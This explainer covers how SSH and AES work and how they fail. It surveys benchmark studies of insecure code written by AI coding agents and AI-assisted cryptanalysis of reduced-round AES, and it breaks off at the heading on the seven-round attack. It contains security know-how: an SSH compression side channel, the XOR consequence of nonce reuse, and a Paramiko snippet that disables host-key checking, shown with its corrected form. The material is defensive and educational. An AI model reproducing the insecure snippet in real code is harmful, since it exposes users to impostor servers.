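# Can AI-written insecure code and AI attacks on SSH and AES be studied safely and lawfully?

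## What do SSH and AES protect, and where can they fail?

Secure Shell (SSH) is a protocol for logging in to and controlling a remote computer over an encrypted connection. Administrators use it to run servers, and programmers use it to send code to shared repositories. The Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) is the most widely used cipher that encrypts and decrypts with the same secret key. SSH protects data in transit across a network, and many SSH connections use AES to encrypt that data. AES also protects data at rest, meaning data stored on a disk or in a database. A laptop with full-disk encryption, for example, typically uses AES to encrypt everything it stores.

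Two computers create new keys for each SSH connection and can delete them afterwards. But a disk encryption key has to last as long as the data on the disk, so someone must store it safely for years or be able to derive it again from a password.

Coding agents, which are AI systems that write, run and revise code over many steps, now produce a good deal of software, including software that handles passwords and keys. Researchers also use these agents to attack the encryption that AES and SSH provide. Understanding the results requires some knowledge of how both work.

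### How AES works

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) called for new cipher designs in 1997 and in 2000 chose Rijndael, by Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen. NIST's *Advanced Encryption Standard (AES)* (2001) specifies the cipher. AES is a block cipher that turns a 128-bit (16-byte) block into another 128-bit block. The key determines which output each input produces, and anyone who holds it can reverse the steps. The key has 128, 192 or 256 bits, and the versions are called AES-128, AES-192 and AES-256.

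AES arranges the 16 bytes in a four-by-four square, combines them with key material, and then repeats one scrambling step, the round. AES-128 has 10 rounds, AES-192 has 12 and AES-256 has 14. A round consists of four operations:

1. A fixed table replaces every byte with another. The byte 53 (in hexadecimal notation), for instance, always becomes ed.
2. The rows of the square shift sideways: the top row stays put, and the rows below it move by one, two and three places, with bytes that drop off one end returning at the other.
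3. A matrix multiplication recombines the four bytes of each column, so that every new byte depends on all four old ones.
4. The cipher combines the square with a round key, a 128-bit value that it derives from the main key.

The final round leaves out the column mixing. Everything except the key is public, and each operation is easy to undo on its own, so the cipher's strength comes from repeating them. If one byte of the input changes, four bytes differ after the first round, all in one column. In the second round, the row shift moves those four bytes into four different columns and the column mixing spreads the change to all 16 bytes, with eight more rounds still to follow. The substitution table is essential because the other operations are linear. Without it, an attacker could write the cipher as a system of linear equations and solve for the key.

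AES encrypts data in 16-byte blocks, and most messages are longer than that. If a program encrypted each block separately, equal blocks of text would produce equal blocks of ciphertext, and an observer could see where the message repeats. NIST requires users to pair AES with an approved or recommended mode of operation, a procedure for applying a block cipher to data. A programmer who chooses a bad mode can leak information even if the cipher is sound.

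The simplest attack on AES is to try every key. AES-128 has 2¹²⁸ keys, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. A machine that tried 10¹⁸ keys a second would need 3.4 × 10²⁰ seconds to try them all, or about 10¹³ years, which is several hundred times the age of the universe. On average, it would find the right key halfway through. A million such machines would still need about ten million years to try every key.

Anyone who hopes to break AES therefore needs a shortcut. Searching for such shortcuts is part of cryptanalysis, the study of how to break ciphers and other cryptographic schemes. Cryptanalysts count an attack as a theoretical break if it takes less work than the scheme's stated security level, even if nobody could carry it out in practice. *CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an attack that takes 2⁹⁰ operations against a scheme with a stated security level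 of 128 bits. Researchers also study reduced-round ciphers, which are weakened versions with fewer rounds. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that an AI model improved the best known attack on seven-round AES-128.

### How SSH works

AES works only if both parties already share a key. Two computers that have never been in contact don't have one, so SSH has to establish it over a network where anyone may be listening. *The Secure Shell (SSH) Protocol Architecture* (Ylonen and Lonvick, 2006) describes a protocol with three components, which a connection goes through in order. First, the computers agree on a secret and the user's machine (the client) checks the server's identity. Then the user logs in, and after that the data flows.

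Two sides can agree on a secret through public-key cryptography, which uses a published key and a private one. The classic method is the Diffie–Hellman exchange, in which both sides know a prime number p and a base g. The client picks a secret number x and sends gˣ mod p, the remainder when gˣ is divided by p. The server picks a secret number y and sends gʸ mod p. Each side raises the number it received to the power of its own secret number and takes the remainder, so both get gˣʸ mod p. With the toy values p = 23, g = 5, x = 3 and y = 4, the client sends 10, the server sends 4, and both compute 18. An eavesdropper sees 23, 5, 10 and 4 and has to work out x or y. This is easy with numbers this small, but no known method makes it feasible on ordinary computers when p is well chosen and has many hundreds of digits. Newer versions of the exchange use elliptic curves instead of remainders.

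A shared secret is of little use if the other party is an impostor, so each server has a long-term host key. The server signs data from the key exchange with the private half, and the client verifies the signature with the public half. The client must know the right public key beforehand, either from its own list or through a certificate from an authority it trusts. Ylonen and Lonvick also describe a looser option, where the client accepts an unknown key on the first visit, saves it, and checks the server's key against it on every later visit.

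Next the user logs in. The user's computer may sign a message with the user's private key, and the server checks the signature against a stored public key. The signature covers an identifier unique to the session, so an attacker who records it cannot replay it in another session. The user may instead send a password. The connection is encrypted by this point, so an eavesdropper cannot read the password, though the server can. An attacker can choose among the login methods the server accepts, so login is only as secure as the weakest one.

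Once the user has logged in, the connection carries commands, files and the traffic of other programs, often in separate channels. Public-key methods are used to agree on keys and usually to log the user in, while a symmetric cipher such as AES encrypts the traffic. Each packet also carries a check value that exposes tampering. The two computers negotiate which cipher to use. Ylonen and Lonvick (2006) listed more than a dozen options in *The Secure Shell (SSH) Transport Layer Protocol* and recommended AES with a 128-bit key. Preferences have since changed, and OpenSSH's *release 10.0* (2025), a version of the most widely used SSH software, puts a cipher named ChaCha20 ahead of AES.

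A break of AES would therefore expose only the SSH sessions that use it. A break of the key agreement would be worse. OpenSSH's developers point out that a connection's privacy depends entirely on the key agreement, since an attacker who recovers the shared secret can decrypt the whole session, whichever cipher it uses. Attackers can also record encrypted sessions today and decrypt them once they have the means, a tactic called "store now, decrypt later".

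OpenSSH's developers worry most about quantum computers. A large enough one could solve the mathematical problems behind today's common key-agreement and signature methods. None that large exists yet, and the estimates OpenSSH cites for when one will arrive range from 5 to 20 years. Post-quantum cryptography consists of public-key methods designed to withstand such machines. These methods run on ordinary computers and rely on different mathematical problems, and OpenSSH has used them for key agreement by default since 2022. Post-quantum signatures are less urgent, because forging a signature in ten years would not decrypt a session recorded today.

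### Four layers at which protection can fail

A headline that an AI system "broke SSH" could refer to a failure in any of four layers: the mathematics of the algorithms, the protocol that combines them, the code that implements both, or the deployment, which covers keys, passwords and settings.

A mathematical flaw in an algorithm affects every program that uses it, however carefully the program was written. SIKE, a candidate for post-quantum key agreement, reached the fourth round of NIST's selection process before cryptanalysts broke it. According to Anthropic, the complete break took an hour on a laptop. The damage was small because no one had deployed SIKE as a standard, but it could be very large for an algorithm already in use. Fluri and colleagues note that one such break undermines every system built on the algorithm at once, may expose past data, and can take years to repair because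 the algorithm is built into hardware and firmware.

At the protocol layer, the algorithms are sound but the rules for combining them are flawed. SSH can compress data before encrypting it, and the usual kind of compression replaces a repeated string with a short pointer to its earlier occurrence. All channels in a session share one memory of earlier text. If an attacker can feed text into one channel while another carries a secret, a guess that matches part of the secret makes the compressed data slightly shorter, and the length of the encrypted packets reveals the match. The attacker can then learn the secret piece by piece without breaking the cipher. Fabian Bäumer and Marcus Brinkmann described this attack in 2026, and OpenSSH (2026) responded in October by switching off the part of the compression that causes the leak. Its documentation had already advised against compression on connections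 that mix trusted and untrusted traffic. The flaw is in the protocol because Ylonen and Lonvick (2006) specified that the compression state carries over from one packet to the next, so a programmer who followed the specification faithfully would have reproduced the weakness.

Implementation failures are mistakes in code, and they account for most of the harm done by insecure code from coding agents. In November 2026, the OpenSSH developers rushed out a fix for a flaw that let attackers past the password check on some Linux systems. Certain accounts on those systems accepted any extremely long password (Arghire, 2026, *OpenSSH Rushes Patches for 'SSHole' Authentication Bypass*). The flaw affected only systems that use musl, a compact version of the standard C library, without PAM, the usual Linux login framework. The encryption still worked as intended. NIST also warns that an AES program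 can leak information about its key through the time a computation takes, even when every output is correct.

Deployment failures happen when people use sound software insecurely. For example, a user might ignore a warning that a familiar server's key has changed. The warning may be harmless, since administrators do replace keys, but it may also mean that an attacker is relaying messages between the two machines and reading all of them, including the password. A guessable password or a private key left in a public folder does similar damage. Ylonen and Lonvick state that if an attacker controls the server, every session on it is compromised, and that SSH offers no remedy.

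Some failures are hard to assign to a single layer. SSH's designers deliberately allowed clients to skip the host-key check on a first connection. They reasoned that people would not adopt a secure tool that was hard to use, and that even unchecked SSH was far better than the unencrypted programs it replaced. An attack on such a connection exploits both the user's decision to skip the check and the protocol's decision to allow it. The November password flaw is also hard to assign, because the OpenSSH developers say its root cause lies outside their software.

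Even so, the severity of a failure and the speed of its repair depend much on the layer where it occurs. *OpenSSH 10.6p2 released* (Hansteen, 2026) reproduces the announcement in which the developer Damien Miller writes that the team had learned of the password flaw only the day before. A replacement for a broken AES could not reach the world's devices nearly that quickly.

### How researchers test encryption

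To judge whether an attack works, we must first state what the attacker can do. The most common assumption for ciphers like AES is the chosen-plaintext model, in which the attacker can choose any text and see its encryption under a fixed key they do not know, and can do this many times. The model is deliberately generous to the attacker, because a cipher that withstands such an attacker also withstands one who can only listen. It is also somewhat realistic, since the compression attack on SSH depends on an attacker who can insert their own text into someone else's encrypted session.

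A security game turns such a model into a test with a definite result. A challenger holds the secrets, and the attacker wins only by achieving a stated break. In the standard game for chosen-plaintext attacks, the challenger picks a secret key and flips a coin. The attacker submits two messages of equal length, m₀ and m₁. The challenger encrypts m₀ or m₁, depending on the coin, and returns the result, and the attacker has to say which message it was. The attacker may request other encryptions before and after. Blind guessing succeeds half the time, so cryptographers measure the attacker's advantage:

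advantage = |Pr(correct guess) − ½|

An encryption scheme passes if no attacker with realistic computing power can raise the advantage noticeably above zero. AES fails this game if a program applies it to each block separately. The attacker requests the encryption of m₀ in advance, compares it with the challenger's answer, and always guesses correctly. A good mode of operation prevents this by mixing a fresh value into each encryption. In other games, the attacker has a different goal, such as recovering the key or forging a message that the receiver accepts as genuine.

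Games of this kind suit AI agents well because a computer can check whether an attack works, so no human has to judge whether the agent's explanation sounds plausible. In the benchmark by Fluri and colleagues, an agent reads a scheme's source code and documentation, looks for a weakness, and writes an attack script. The script sends queries to a separate program that holds all the secrets and answers only what the rules permit. The benchmark then runs the script again with fresh random values, so a lucky guess or a memorized key does not count. The method's one large limitation is that it can only confirm attacks that are fast enough to run. Experts still need to check the argument for a theoretical attack that would take 2⁹⁹ steps.

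Unlike a cipher in a game, an SSH server usually has an owner and users. Four kinds of rules affect what researchers may test and publish. Computer-crime law depends mostly on authorization, which is the system owner's permission to test it. AI companies' terms limit what customers may ask a model to do, even on the customers' own machines. Ethics reviewers at universities and scientific venues consider who could be harmed. Disclosure practice covers whom researchers tell about a vulnerability and when. The usual practice is coordinated disclosure, in which the people who can fix the flaw learn of it before the public does.

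## How often do coding agents write insecure code, and how well do they use encryption?

Published figures for insecure AI-written code range from a fraction of one percent to 87%, mainly because researchers measure different things. Some run a scanner over generated code and count known types of flaw. Others attack the code in a sandbox, an isolated environment where a successful attack harms nobody. A few trace vulnerabilities in published software back to changes that an AI tool wrote.

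### Scanning generated code

A static scanner checks a program's code without running it and flags passages that match known flaws. Scanning is easy to repeat for every new model, and Veracode, a company that sells scanning tools, has done so since 2025. In the test described in Veracode's *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026), each model gets 80 unfinished functions, each with a comment saying what it should do. The tasks cover four programming languages and four types of flaw, with five tasks for every combination. A model can complete any of the functions securely or insecurely, and the prompt does not mention security.

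Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) found an average pass rate of 56%, almost the same as the 55% in the company's first report. Nearly all the code was syntactically correct. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did best with 68%, below the 72% scored by the previous year's leader, according to The Next Web's *AI writes half our code now* (2026). Veracode tested raw models that answered once, so its results don't measure the security of the code companies ship. Before code ships, an agent can run and revise it, and a human reviewer can reject it.

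Pass rates also varied widely by type of vulnerability. Models passed 87% of the tasks on cryptographic algorithms and 83% of those on SQL injection, where a user's input becomes part of a database command. They passed only 15% on cross-site scripting, where one user's input runs as code in another user's browser, and 12% on log injection, where an attacker forges log entries. The headline average would have been about 85% if Veracode had tested only the two easy types, and about 14% if it had tested only the two hard ones. The headline also seems to cover a different set of models than the breakdown, because each type had 20 tasks and the four pass rates average 49%, which doesn't match the headline.

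Help Net Security's *AI coding agents keep repeating decade-old security mistakes* describes a test by DryRun Security, another company that sells code-review tools. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6, Codex with GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro each built a web app for tracking children's allergies and a racing game with player accounts, from specifications that gave no security guidance. The agents delivered their work as pull requests, which are sets of code changes submitted for review. DryRun's own AI reviewer scanned each one and found at least one vulnerability in 26 of 30, or 87%.

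DryRun also counted 143 issues in 38 scans. That total probably counts some flaws more than once, because there were more scans than pull requests and DryRun also scanned the whole applications. The final scans of the six finished applications found 53 issues, and the web app's starting code already had nine.

Many of DryRun's findings concern code that the agents wrote but never connected. All three agents built a correct login check for ordinary web requests to the game, but none applied it to the live connection that players use during a race. Every codebase also contained a limit on how often a user may try something, such as a password, but no agent switched it on. As Help Net Security points out, scanners that look for suspicious patterns miss flaws like these because no single line is wrong.

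Scanners also raise false alarms. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *SecureVibeBench*, manually checked 120 AI-written programs that a popular scanner had flagged. They found that 11.4% were clearly vulnerable, 39.0% could be dangerous under specific conditions, and 49.6% had no vulnerability. DryRun says its tool found 88% of the flaws its staff had planted in an earlier test, but that rate doesn't measure false alarms.

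### Attacking generated code in a sandbox

If an attack on a running program succeeds, the flaw is real. Chen and colleagues used this principle to build SecureVibeBench, a set of 105 tasks from 41 open-source C and C++ projects. They began with 4,993 known vulnerabilities, most of which their checks later eliminated. They searched each project's history for the change that had introduced the vulnerability. They confirmed a candidate change only if a program that triggers the flaw succeeded on the code after the change and failed on the code before it.

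An agent then receives the project as it stood just before the mistake, along with a description of the feature the human programmer was adding. The description doesn't mention security. The agent's version has to behave like the original in the project's tests and withstand the attack program. A scanner also looks for new flaws, and the benchmark labels any it finds "suspicious" because the scanner raises some false alarms.

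Chen and colleagues compared 15 combinations of agent framework and model. The combinations solved an average of 11.6% of the tasks both correctly and securely. The best one, the open-source framework SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4.5, solved 46.7% of the tasks correctly but only 23.8% both correctly and securely, so about half of its working solutions had a known or suspected security problem.

In *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a larger gap. "Vibe coding" means describing what software should do and leaving the code to an agent. Their benchmark, SusVibes, has 186 tasks from 100 projects and covers 79 types of flaw. SWE-agent with Claude 4 Sonnet solved 11.8% of the tasks correctly and securely, and 79.3% of the agents' working solutions were insecure.

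These models date from 2025. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tests newer ones. Some of its authors are members of Alibaba's Qwen team. The benchmark turns each of 150 real vulnerabilities into three tasks: filling in a missing function, writing a whole file, and rebuilding a larger part of the project. The agent works without internet access from a specification that describes only what the code should do. Hidden tests then check whether the program works and whether a prepared attack succeeds.

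Five of the six models produced working code for about 90% of the 450 tasks. Claude Fable 5 did best on security, with code that both worked and withstood the attack for 25.1% of the tasks, and the other five scored between 16.4% and 24.7%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol produced working code for 89.1% of the tasks and code that was also secure for 24.7%, so about 72% of its working code was vulnerable. The low scores of 2025 came partly from agents that couldn't write working code, whereas most of the newer failures are working programs that can be attacked.

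For example, in one attempt Kimi-K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, had to rebuild a component that imports settings from an uploaded archive. It wrote 33 checks of its own, found a bug with corrupt archives and fixed it. The component passed all 14 functional tests but failed all four security tests, because its parser lets an uploaded file determine which kinds of object the program creates. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol used the safe version of the same parser.

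How often agents avoid a flaw depends a lot on its type. Wu and colleagues found that agents produced working and secure code in 34.3% of attempts on memory-safety tasks, where the fix is often a check near the affected code, and in 0.7% of attempts on tasks involving flaws that expose private information. To prevent those flaws, an agent has to work out which data a response should withhold, without guidance from the specification. Wu and colleagues conclude that agents secure code as a side effect of writing it well and seldom consider how someone might attack it after release.

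They then added one sentence to every task, asking for an implementation that was secure and free of plausible vulnerabilities. GPT-5.6-Sol's score rose from 24.7% to 46.2%, with almost no loss of functionality. Two other models gained 16 to 17 points, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro gained only one. So some of the failures in the main test came from models that could write secure code but didn't unless asked. Even with the reminder, nearly half of GPT-5.6-Sol's working code remained vulnerable, and the rates for exposed information barely changed.

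The software that runs a model also affects how secure its code is. Endor Labs, another security company, ran Claude Fable 5 on its own set of 200 tasks. Compagna (2026) reports in *Claude Fable 5 Mythos grade hype* that the model passed 19.0% of the security tests under Claude Code. Endor Labs' *Claude Fable 5 take two* reports that it passed 29% under a different agent, Cursor. A later version, Fable 5.1, leads the company's ranking on both function and security, according to Endor Labs' *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot*.

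A sandbox test can only show that a program withstands the attacks someone has prepared, so code that passes may still contain other vulnerabilities. Because each task needs a working attack, the tests also cover only flaws that people have already found and understood.

The tasks come mostly from public projects that the models may have seen in training, so memory can make a model look worse or better than it would on new code. Wu and colleagues had security experts examine 120 failed attempts and found that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol often reproduced the original code from memory, including the vulnerability. A model may also remember the published fix and score well without understanding the problem. Endor Labs treats that as cheating and excludes confirmed cases, which it recognizes by signs such as long comments copied word for word from the real project.

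### Tracing published vulnerabilities

Scans and sandbox tests both measure code written at a researcher's request. To study software that people use, Georgia Tech's Systems Software & Security Lab started a project in May 2025 that looks for CVEs, the entries in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, caused by AI-written code. Nobody had tracked such vulnerabilities before, according to Georgia Tech's *Bad Vibes*.

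AppSec Labs' *AI wrote the code the CVE is still yours* describes how the system follows a vulnerability back through the project's version history to the commit, or saved change, that introduced it. The system then looks for more than 15 kinds of trace that AI tools leave, such as a bot's email address or a line that names Copilot as co-author.

By 24 March 2026, Georgia Tech's SSLab had scanned 46,831 advisories for its *Vibe Security Radar* and listed 78 AI-linked CVEs, 43 of them critical or high in severity. The monthly count rose from six in January to 15 in February and at least 35 in March, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*. An increase in the amount of AI-written code would produce such a rise even if the code's quality stayed the same or improved.

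Dividing 78 by 46,831 gives 0.17%, which is not a meaningful rate of AI-made vulnerabilities. Only 24% of the advisories came with a fix, and without one it is hard to tell which lines were at fault. Even with a fix, AI involvement often leaves no trace. Hanqing Zhao, a researcher on the project, warned in The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure* that the confirmed cases are a lower bound and not a ratio. He gave the example of OpenClaw, an open-source project with more than 300 advisories that seems to be largely AI-written. The lab could confirm only about 20 cases there because the developers' history retains few traces of AI. If AI wrote nearly all of OpenClaw, tracing missed more than nine in ten of its AI-made vulnerabilities.

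The method also misses flaws that nobody has found and published. Popular projects attract more scrutiny than a small company's internal tools, and a vulnerability may go unnoticed for years. The lab may also include some cases wrongly, since it uses a language model to verify them, and its site warns of errors and omissions.

Pull requests can reveal flaws before anyone reports them. In *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests*, Rabbi, Turzo and colleagues (2026) examined more than 33,000 pull requests by AI agents and found 675 that dealt with security. These introduced a small set of recurring weaknesses, and maintainers still accepted many of the flawed ones. When maintainers rejected a request, it was often because of inactivity or a lack of tests.

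Agents fix vulnerabilities as well as cause them, and a count of AI-made flaws leaves out the fixes. *Agents on the Patch Path* (Segal, Segal and colleagues, 2026) looks for the same kinds of trace in commits that fix published vulnerabilities.

### Why the rates cannot be compared

Each of these figures has a different denominator:

| Source | What the figure describes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Veracode | Short functions free of the tested flaw, average of raw models | 56% |
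| DryRun, in Help Net Security | Pull requests with at least one flaw | 87% |
| Chen and colleagues | C and C++ tasks with a correct and secure solution, best agent | 23.8% |
| Wu and colleagues | Tasks in seven languages with a working and secure solution, best agent | 25.1% |
| Georgia Tech SSLab | Published vulnerabilities with a visible link to AI | 78 cases |

The size of the unit tested can by itself produce a large difference in measured flaw rates. Suppose each function an agent writes has a 5% chance of containing a flaw, independently of the others. A pull request with 40 functions would contain at least one flaw with probability 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or about 87%, while the same agent would pass 95% of tests on single functions. DryRun's result is therefore compatible with code that is mostly sound, though an attacker may need only one flaw.

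The choice of tasks matters just as much. Each of Veracode's functions could be written with one of four flaws, and the sandbox benchmarks use places in code where a real vulnerability once occurred. Wu and colleagues favored vulnerabilities with long fixes in large projects because these are harder. These benchmarks estimate how often an agent avoids a flaw where one is known to be possible. Most everyday code that agents write, such as a change to a page layout or a calculation in a report, gives them far fewer chances to introduce one.

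So none of these percentages measures the share of AI-written code that is insecure. Estimating it would require a random sample of the code that agents write in practice, reliable labels for who wrote it, and a way to find most of its flaws. The studies that scan or attack code lack such a sample, and those that use tracing lack reliable labels.

The figures are more useful for comparisons within one test. Veracode has run the same tasks for over a year and found hardly any change in the average, which its commercial interest in alarming results doesn't explain. Wu and colleagues, who don't sell a scanner, also found that working code is far more common than secure code. But adding a one-sentence security reminder has a large effect, which shows that tests whose prompts don't mention security understate how securely the models can write code.

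### How human programmers compare

*Asleep at the Keyboard?* (Pearce et al., 2021), the first large study of the subject, tested GitHub Copilot, an early coding assistant, in situations prone to serious weaknesses. About 40% of the 1,689 programs Copilot completed were vulnerable. Many later papers quote that number as if it described AI-written code in general. The study also didn't compare Copilot with human programmers. Perry and colleagues (2022) gave security-related tasks to 47 students and professionals. Those who had an assistant based on OpenAI's Codex model wrote less secure code than those who didn't, and were more likely to overestimate its security.

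Later experiments with professionals have not found that harm. In *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security*, Jost, Horstmann and colleagues (2026) divided 159 developers into three equal groups, which used no AI tool, the free version of Google's Gemini, or the paid version. Each developer wrote a small web application with user accounts, which the researchers scored from 0 to 5 for avoiding common vulnerabilities and storing passwords safely. The groups' scores did not differ significantly, but developers with more programming experience wrote more secure code, whether or not they had Gemini. The researchers chose the sample size to detect a medium-sized effect, so they could have missed a small benefit or harm.

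*Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (Mousavi, Islam and colleagues, 2026) looked at tasks closer to encryption. The researchers had 44 professional developers set up a connection secured with TLS, the protocol that protects web traffic, and a login through Google. Each developer did one task with Copilot and the other without. Copilot helped them write working code but did not significantly improve its security. Only two of the 44 considered security in their prompts, although the researchers had told everyone that they would assess it. This makes the benchmark prompts that don't mention security look realistic.

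Both experiments tested assistants that answer a person's requests, and Copilot ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024. The results provide little evidence about an agent that builds a whole feature on its own.

SecureVibeBench comes closer to a direct comparison, since agents work on the same features as human programmers did. But Chen and colleagues selected only cases where a person had introduced a vulnerability, so the human success rate is zero by design. An agent that avoids the old mistake half the time may still be worse than the average programmer, who usually avoids it. The scanner results are a little more informative. Of the agents' submissions, 4.9% worked and avoided the old vulnerability but had a possible new flaw flagged by the scanner. The figure fell to 2.6% when Chen and colleagues compared the agents' code with the human version instead of the earlier code.

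### How well agents use encryption

Veracode's 87% pass rate on cryptographic algorithms measures only whether programs avoid outdated or broken algorithms. A program can use AES and still expose the data it encrypts, for instance by storing the key where an attacker can read it.

Lu, Spero and colleagues (2026), in *From Retrieved Evidence to Security Outcomes*, tested a wider range of mistakes. They asked two models to write Java programs for 12 security tasks, such as encrypting data, deriving a key from a password or checking a server's certificate. They described each task in three ways and collected 30 programs for each description, or 1,080 per model. They then used a specialized scanner and a manual review to look for 13 types of misuse in the programs that compiled and used the right functions.

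GPT-5.5 misused cryptography in 36.6% of its valid programs. Llama-3.3-70B, an older model with downloadable weights, did so in 58.5%. Neither made a detected mistake with public-key encryption or digital signatures. GPT-5.5 did worst at deriving keys, storing keys and opening TLS connections. Every valid Llama program for encrypting data with a shared key contained at least one misuse.

The misuses on the list have different consequences:

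- A hard-coded key appears in the program's text, so anyone with a copy of the program can decrypt the data. Replacing it requires a new version of the software.
- An outdated algorithm or unsafe mode weakens the encryption itself. An example is the block-by-block use of AES that reveals repeated text.
- A fixed salt or too few iterations make passwords easier to guess. A salt is a random value that ensures two users with the same password get different keys, and the iterations slow down every guess.
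- A missing identity check lets an impostor take the server's place. The connection is still encrypted, but the impostor holds the keys.

DryRun also found hard-coded secrets in its test. In the racing game, all three agents wrote a fallback secret into the code that signs login tokens. According to Help Net Security, an attacker who knows that secret can forge a valid token without stealing anyone's password.

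Lu and colleagues' results probably overstate the problem for a current agent. They turned off GPT-5.5's reasoning and took its first answer, without letting it run or revise the program. A general instruction to write secure, modern code cut its misuse rate by 18.9 percentage points. When the researchers gave it descriptions of common misuses, they found none in 1,016 valid programs. Those descriptions came from the same list they used for grading, so the result shows that the model can follow specific warnings, but not that it would avoid mistakes outside the list.

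*Many Repairs, One Direction* (2026) tries to get a similar effect without a prompt. The researchers compared a model's internal activity on 48,000 pairs of programs, one with a cryptographic misuse and the other with that misuse repaired, and extracted a direction that the repairs had in common. Adding this direction to the activity of five models while they wrote code raised the share of secure programs by 5 to 15 percentage points. The gain was modest but applied across four programming languages and ten types of misuse.

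#### Reused one-time values

Some of the most serious misuses are hard to see. AES-GCM, a common way to encrypt with AES and detect tampering, needs a nonce, a value that a program may use only once with the same key. AES turns the key and nonce into a stream of random-looking bits, and the program combines this stream with the message through XOR, an operation that flips the message's bits wherever the stream has a one. If a program encrypts messages m₁ and m₂ with the same key and nonce, it uses the same stream k for both:

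c₁ ⊕ c₂ = (m₁ ⊕ k) ⊕ (m₂ ⊕ k) = m₁ ⊕ m₂

When AES in counter mode encrypts two messages with the same key and nonce, XORing the ciphertexts cancels out the keystream. An eavesdropper who knows or guesses the first message can then read the second, up to the length of the shorter one, without learning the key. With AES-GCM, a repeated nonce can also let an attacker forge messages. The program still appears to work because its users can decrypt everything.

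In *An Empirical Security Evaluation of LLM-Generated Cryptographic Rust Code*, Elsayed, Fulton and Yang (2026) had three older models write 240 programs that use AES-GCM or a similar scheme, ChaCha20-Poly1305. Only 56 compiled. One of these reused a nonce and another had a hard-coded key. These two critical cryptographic flaws give a rate of 3.6%, but with so few cases the true rate could easily be three times that. They also report vulnerabilities in 57% of the compiled programs, nearly all of them careless error handling that could let an attacker crash the program.

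CodeQL, a widely used general scanner, missed the critical flaws in both broken programs and raised two false warnings about a safe one. The safe program filled the nonce with zeros and then immediately replaced them with random bytes, but CodeQL treated the zeros as the final value. Elsayed and colleagues wrote a small specialized checker that found both flaws, though it missed four of 18 planted flaws in a separate test.

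Asking the models to reason about security first did not help. Only 6.7% of the resulting programs compiled, compared with 35.0% for a plain request. The models often called nonexistent functions to generate nonces. They could state the rule but failed to put it into working code. Newer agents that compile and revise their programs would catch such errors.

#### Skipped SSH identity checks

Automated scripts often skip SSH's host-key check, because an unknown key would otherwise stop the script with an error. The following Python fragment uses Paramiko, a popular SSH library, and accepts any server:

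```python
client = paramiko.SSHClient()
client.set_missing_host_key_policy(paramiko.AutoAddPolicy())
client.connect("hostname", username="username")
```

The corrected form loads the keys that the computer already trusts and refuses all others:

```python
client = paramiko.SSHClient()
client.load_system_host_keys()
client.set_missing_host_key_policy(paramiko.RejectPolicy())
client.connect("hostname", username="username")
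```

The flawed version is weaker than accepting a key on the first connection and checking it afterward. It doesn't load saved keys or save new ones to a file, so every run of the script is a first connection, and an attacker who can redirect it could pose as the server each time. Paramiko refuses unknown keys by default, so someone has to add the line that turns off this protection.

Scanners can easily find this flaw because it is a single recognizable setting. Astral's *ssh-no-host-key-verification (S507)* documents a rule that flags it, and GitHub's *Accepting unknown SSH host keys when using Paramiko* describes the corresponding CodeQL rule, which has a severity of 7.5.

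Repair tools don't always fix insecure code. *SOSecure* (2025) presents a system that finds relevant discussions on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, and has a language model use them to revise insecure code. In one case, the original script had a hard-coded password and the setting that accepts any host key. The revised script asked the user for the password but kept the setting. None of the retrieved discussions mentioned host keys. The revision may even have made matters worse in one respect, because a user who types in a password has no reason to suspect that it could go to an impostor.

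The best counts of skipped identity checks concern TLS, where a program has to verify the server's certificate and name. In the study by Lu and colleagues, every valid Llama program for these two tasks contained a misuse. Only 64.4% of GPT-5.5's certificate-checking programs and 68.9% of its name-checking programs were valid. Models could well make the same mistakes in SSH scripts, but the TLS rates don't measure how often they do.

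### What machine-checked proofs add

The failures so far come from models that had to produce working code and had no one to test its security. Anthropic and its partner Theorem gave Claude a different task, which was to write machine-checkable proofs of security properties. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* announced that Claude had done this for 123 open-source libraries, in some cases after fixing bugs it had found.

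A proof of this kind shows that a program has a stated property for every input the statement covers, whereas a test tries only some inputs. For example, one set of proofs shows that certain test programs built from a library for RISC-V, an open processor design, cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. Such proofs used to take a great deal of expert labor. The one for seL4, a small operating-system kernel, took 20 person-years.

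Readers can trust the proofs without trusting Claude. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, explains that a small program called a proof checker examines every step and rejects an invalid proof, and the AI then has to try again, so it doesn't matter if the model makes things up along the way. The checker plays the same role as the challenger in a security game.

The project's results are compatible with those of the benchmarks. Wu and colleagues gave their agents a description of functions and kept the security tests hidden, while Claude had a precise security goal and a checker that reported every failure. The gains from reminders and lists of misuses also suggest that models write safer code when told what safety requires. These results favor stating security requirements explicitly and having a machine check them wherever possible.

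But a proof covers only the property someone has written down. Memory errors are easy to define in general terms, and they are also the flaws that agents in Wu and colleagues' test avoided most often. Rules about who may see which data differ between applications, and an agent can't prove that a program follows a rule nobody has written down. Even in encryption code, a proof that a routine never crashes would still hold if the routine used the same nonce for every message.

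## Can AI models break AES?

No published attack by people or AI models breaks full AES. Nasr and Carlini's *Cryptanalysis of 7-Round AES via the Algebraic Structure of its S-box* reports that the best attack that recovers a single unknown key dates from 2011 and is only about four times faster than trying every key, so it is far too slow to use.

AI models have had more success with weakened versions of AES. In July 2026, Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that was not yet public, improved the best attack on AES-128 reduced from ten rounds to seven, making it 200 to 800 times faster. In *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto*, the cryptographer JP Aumasson (2026) does not consider the new attack a threat to AES, but finds it noteworthy because new results on the cipher are rare.

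### How the seven-round attack works

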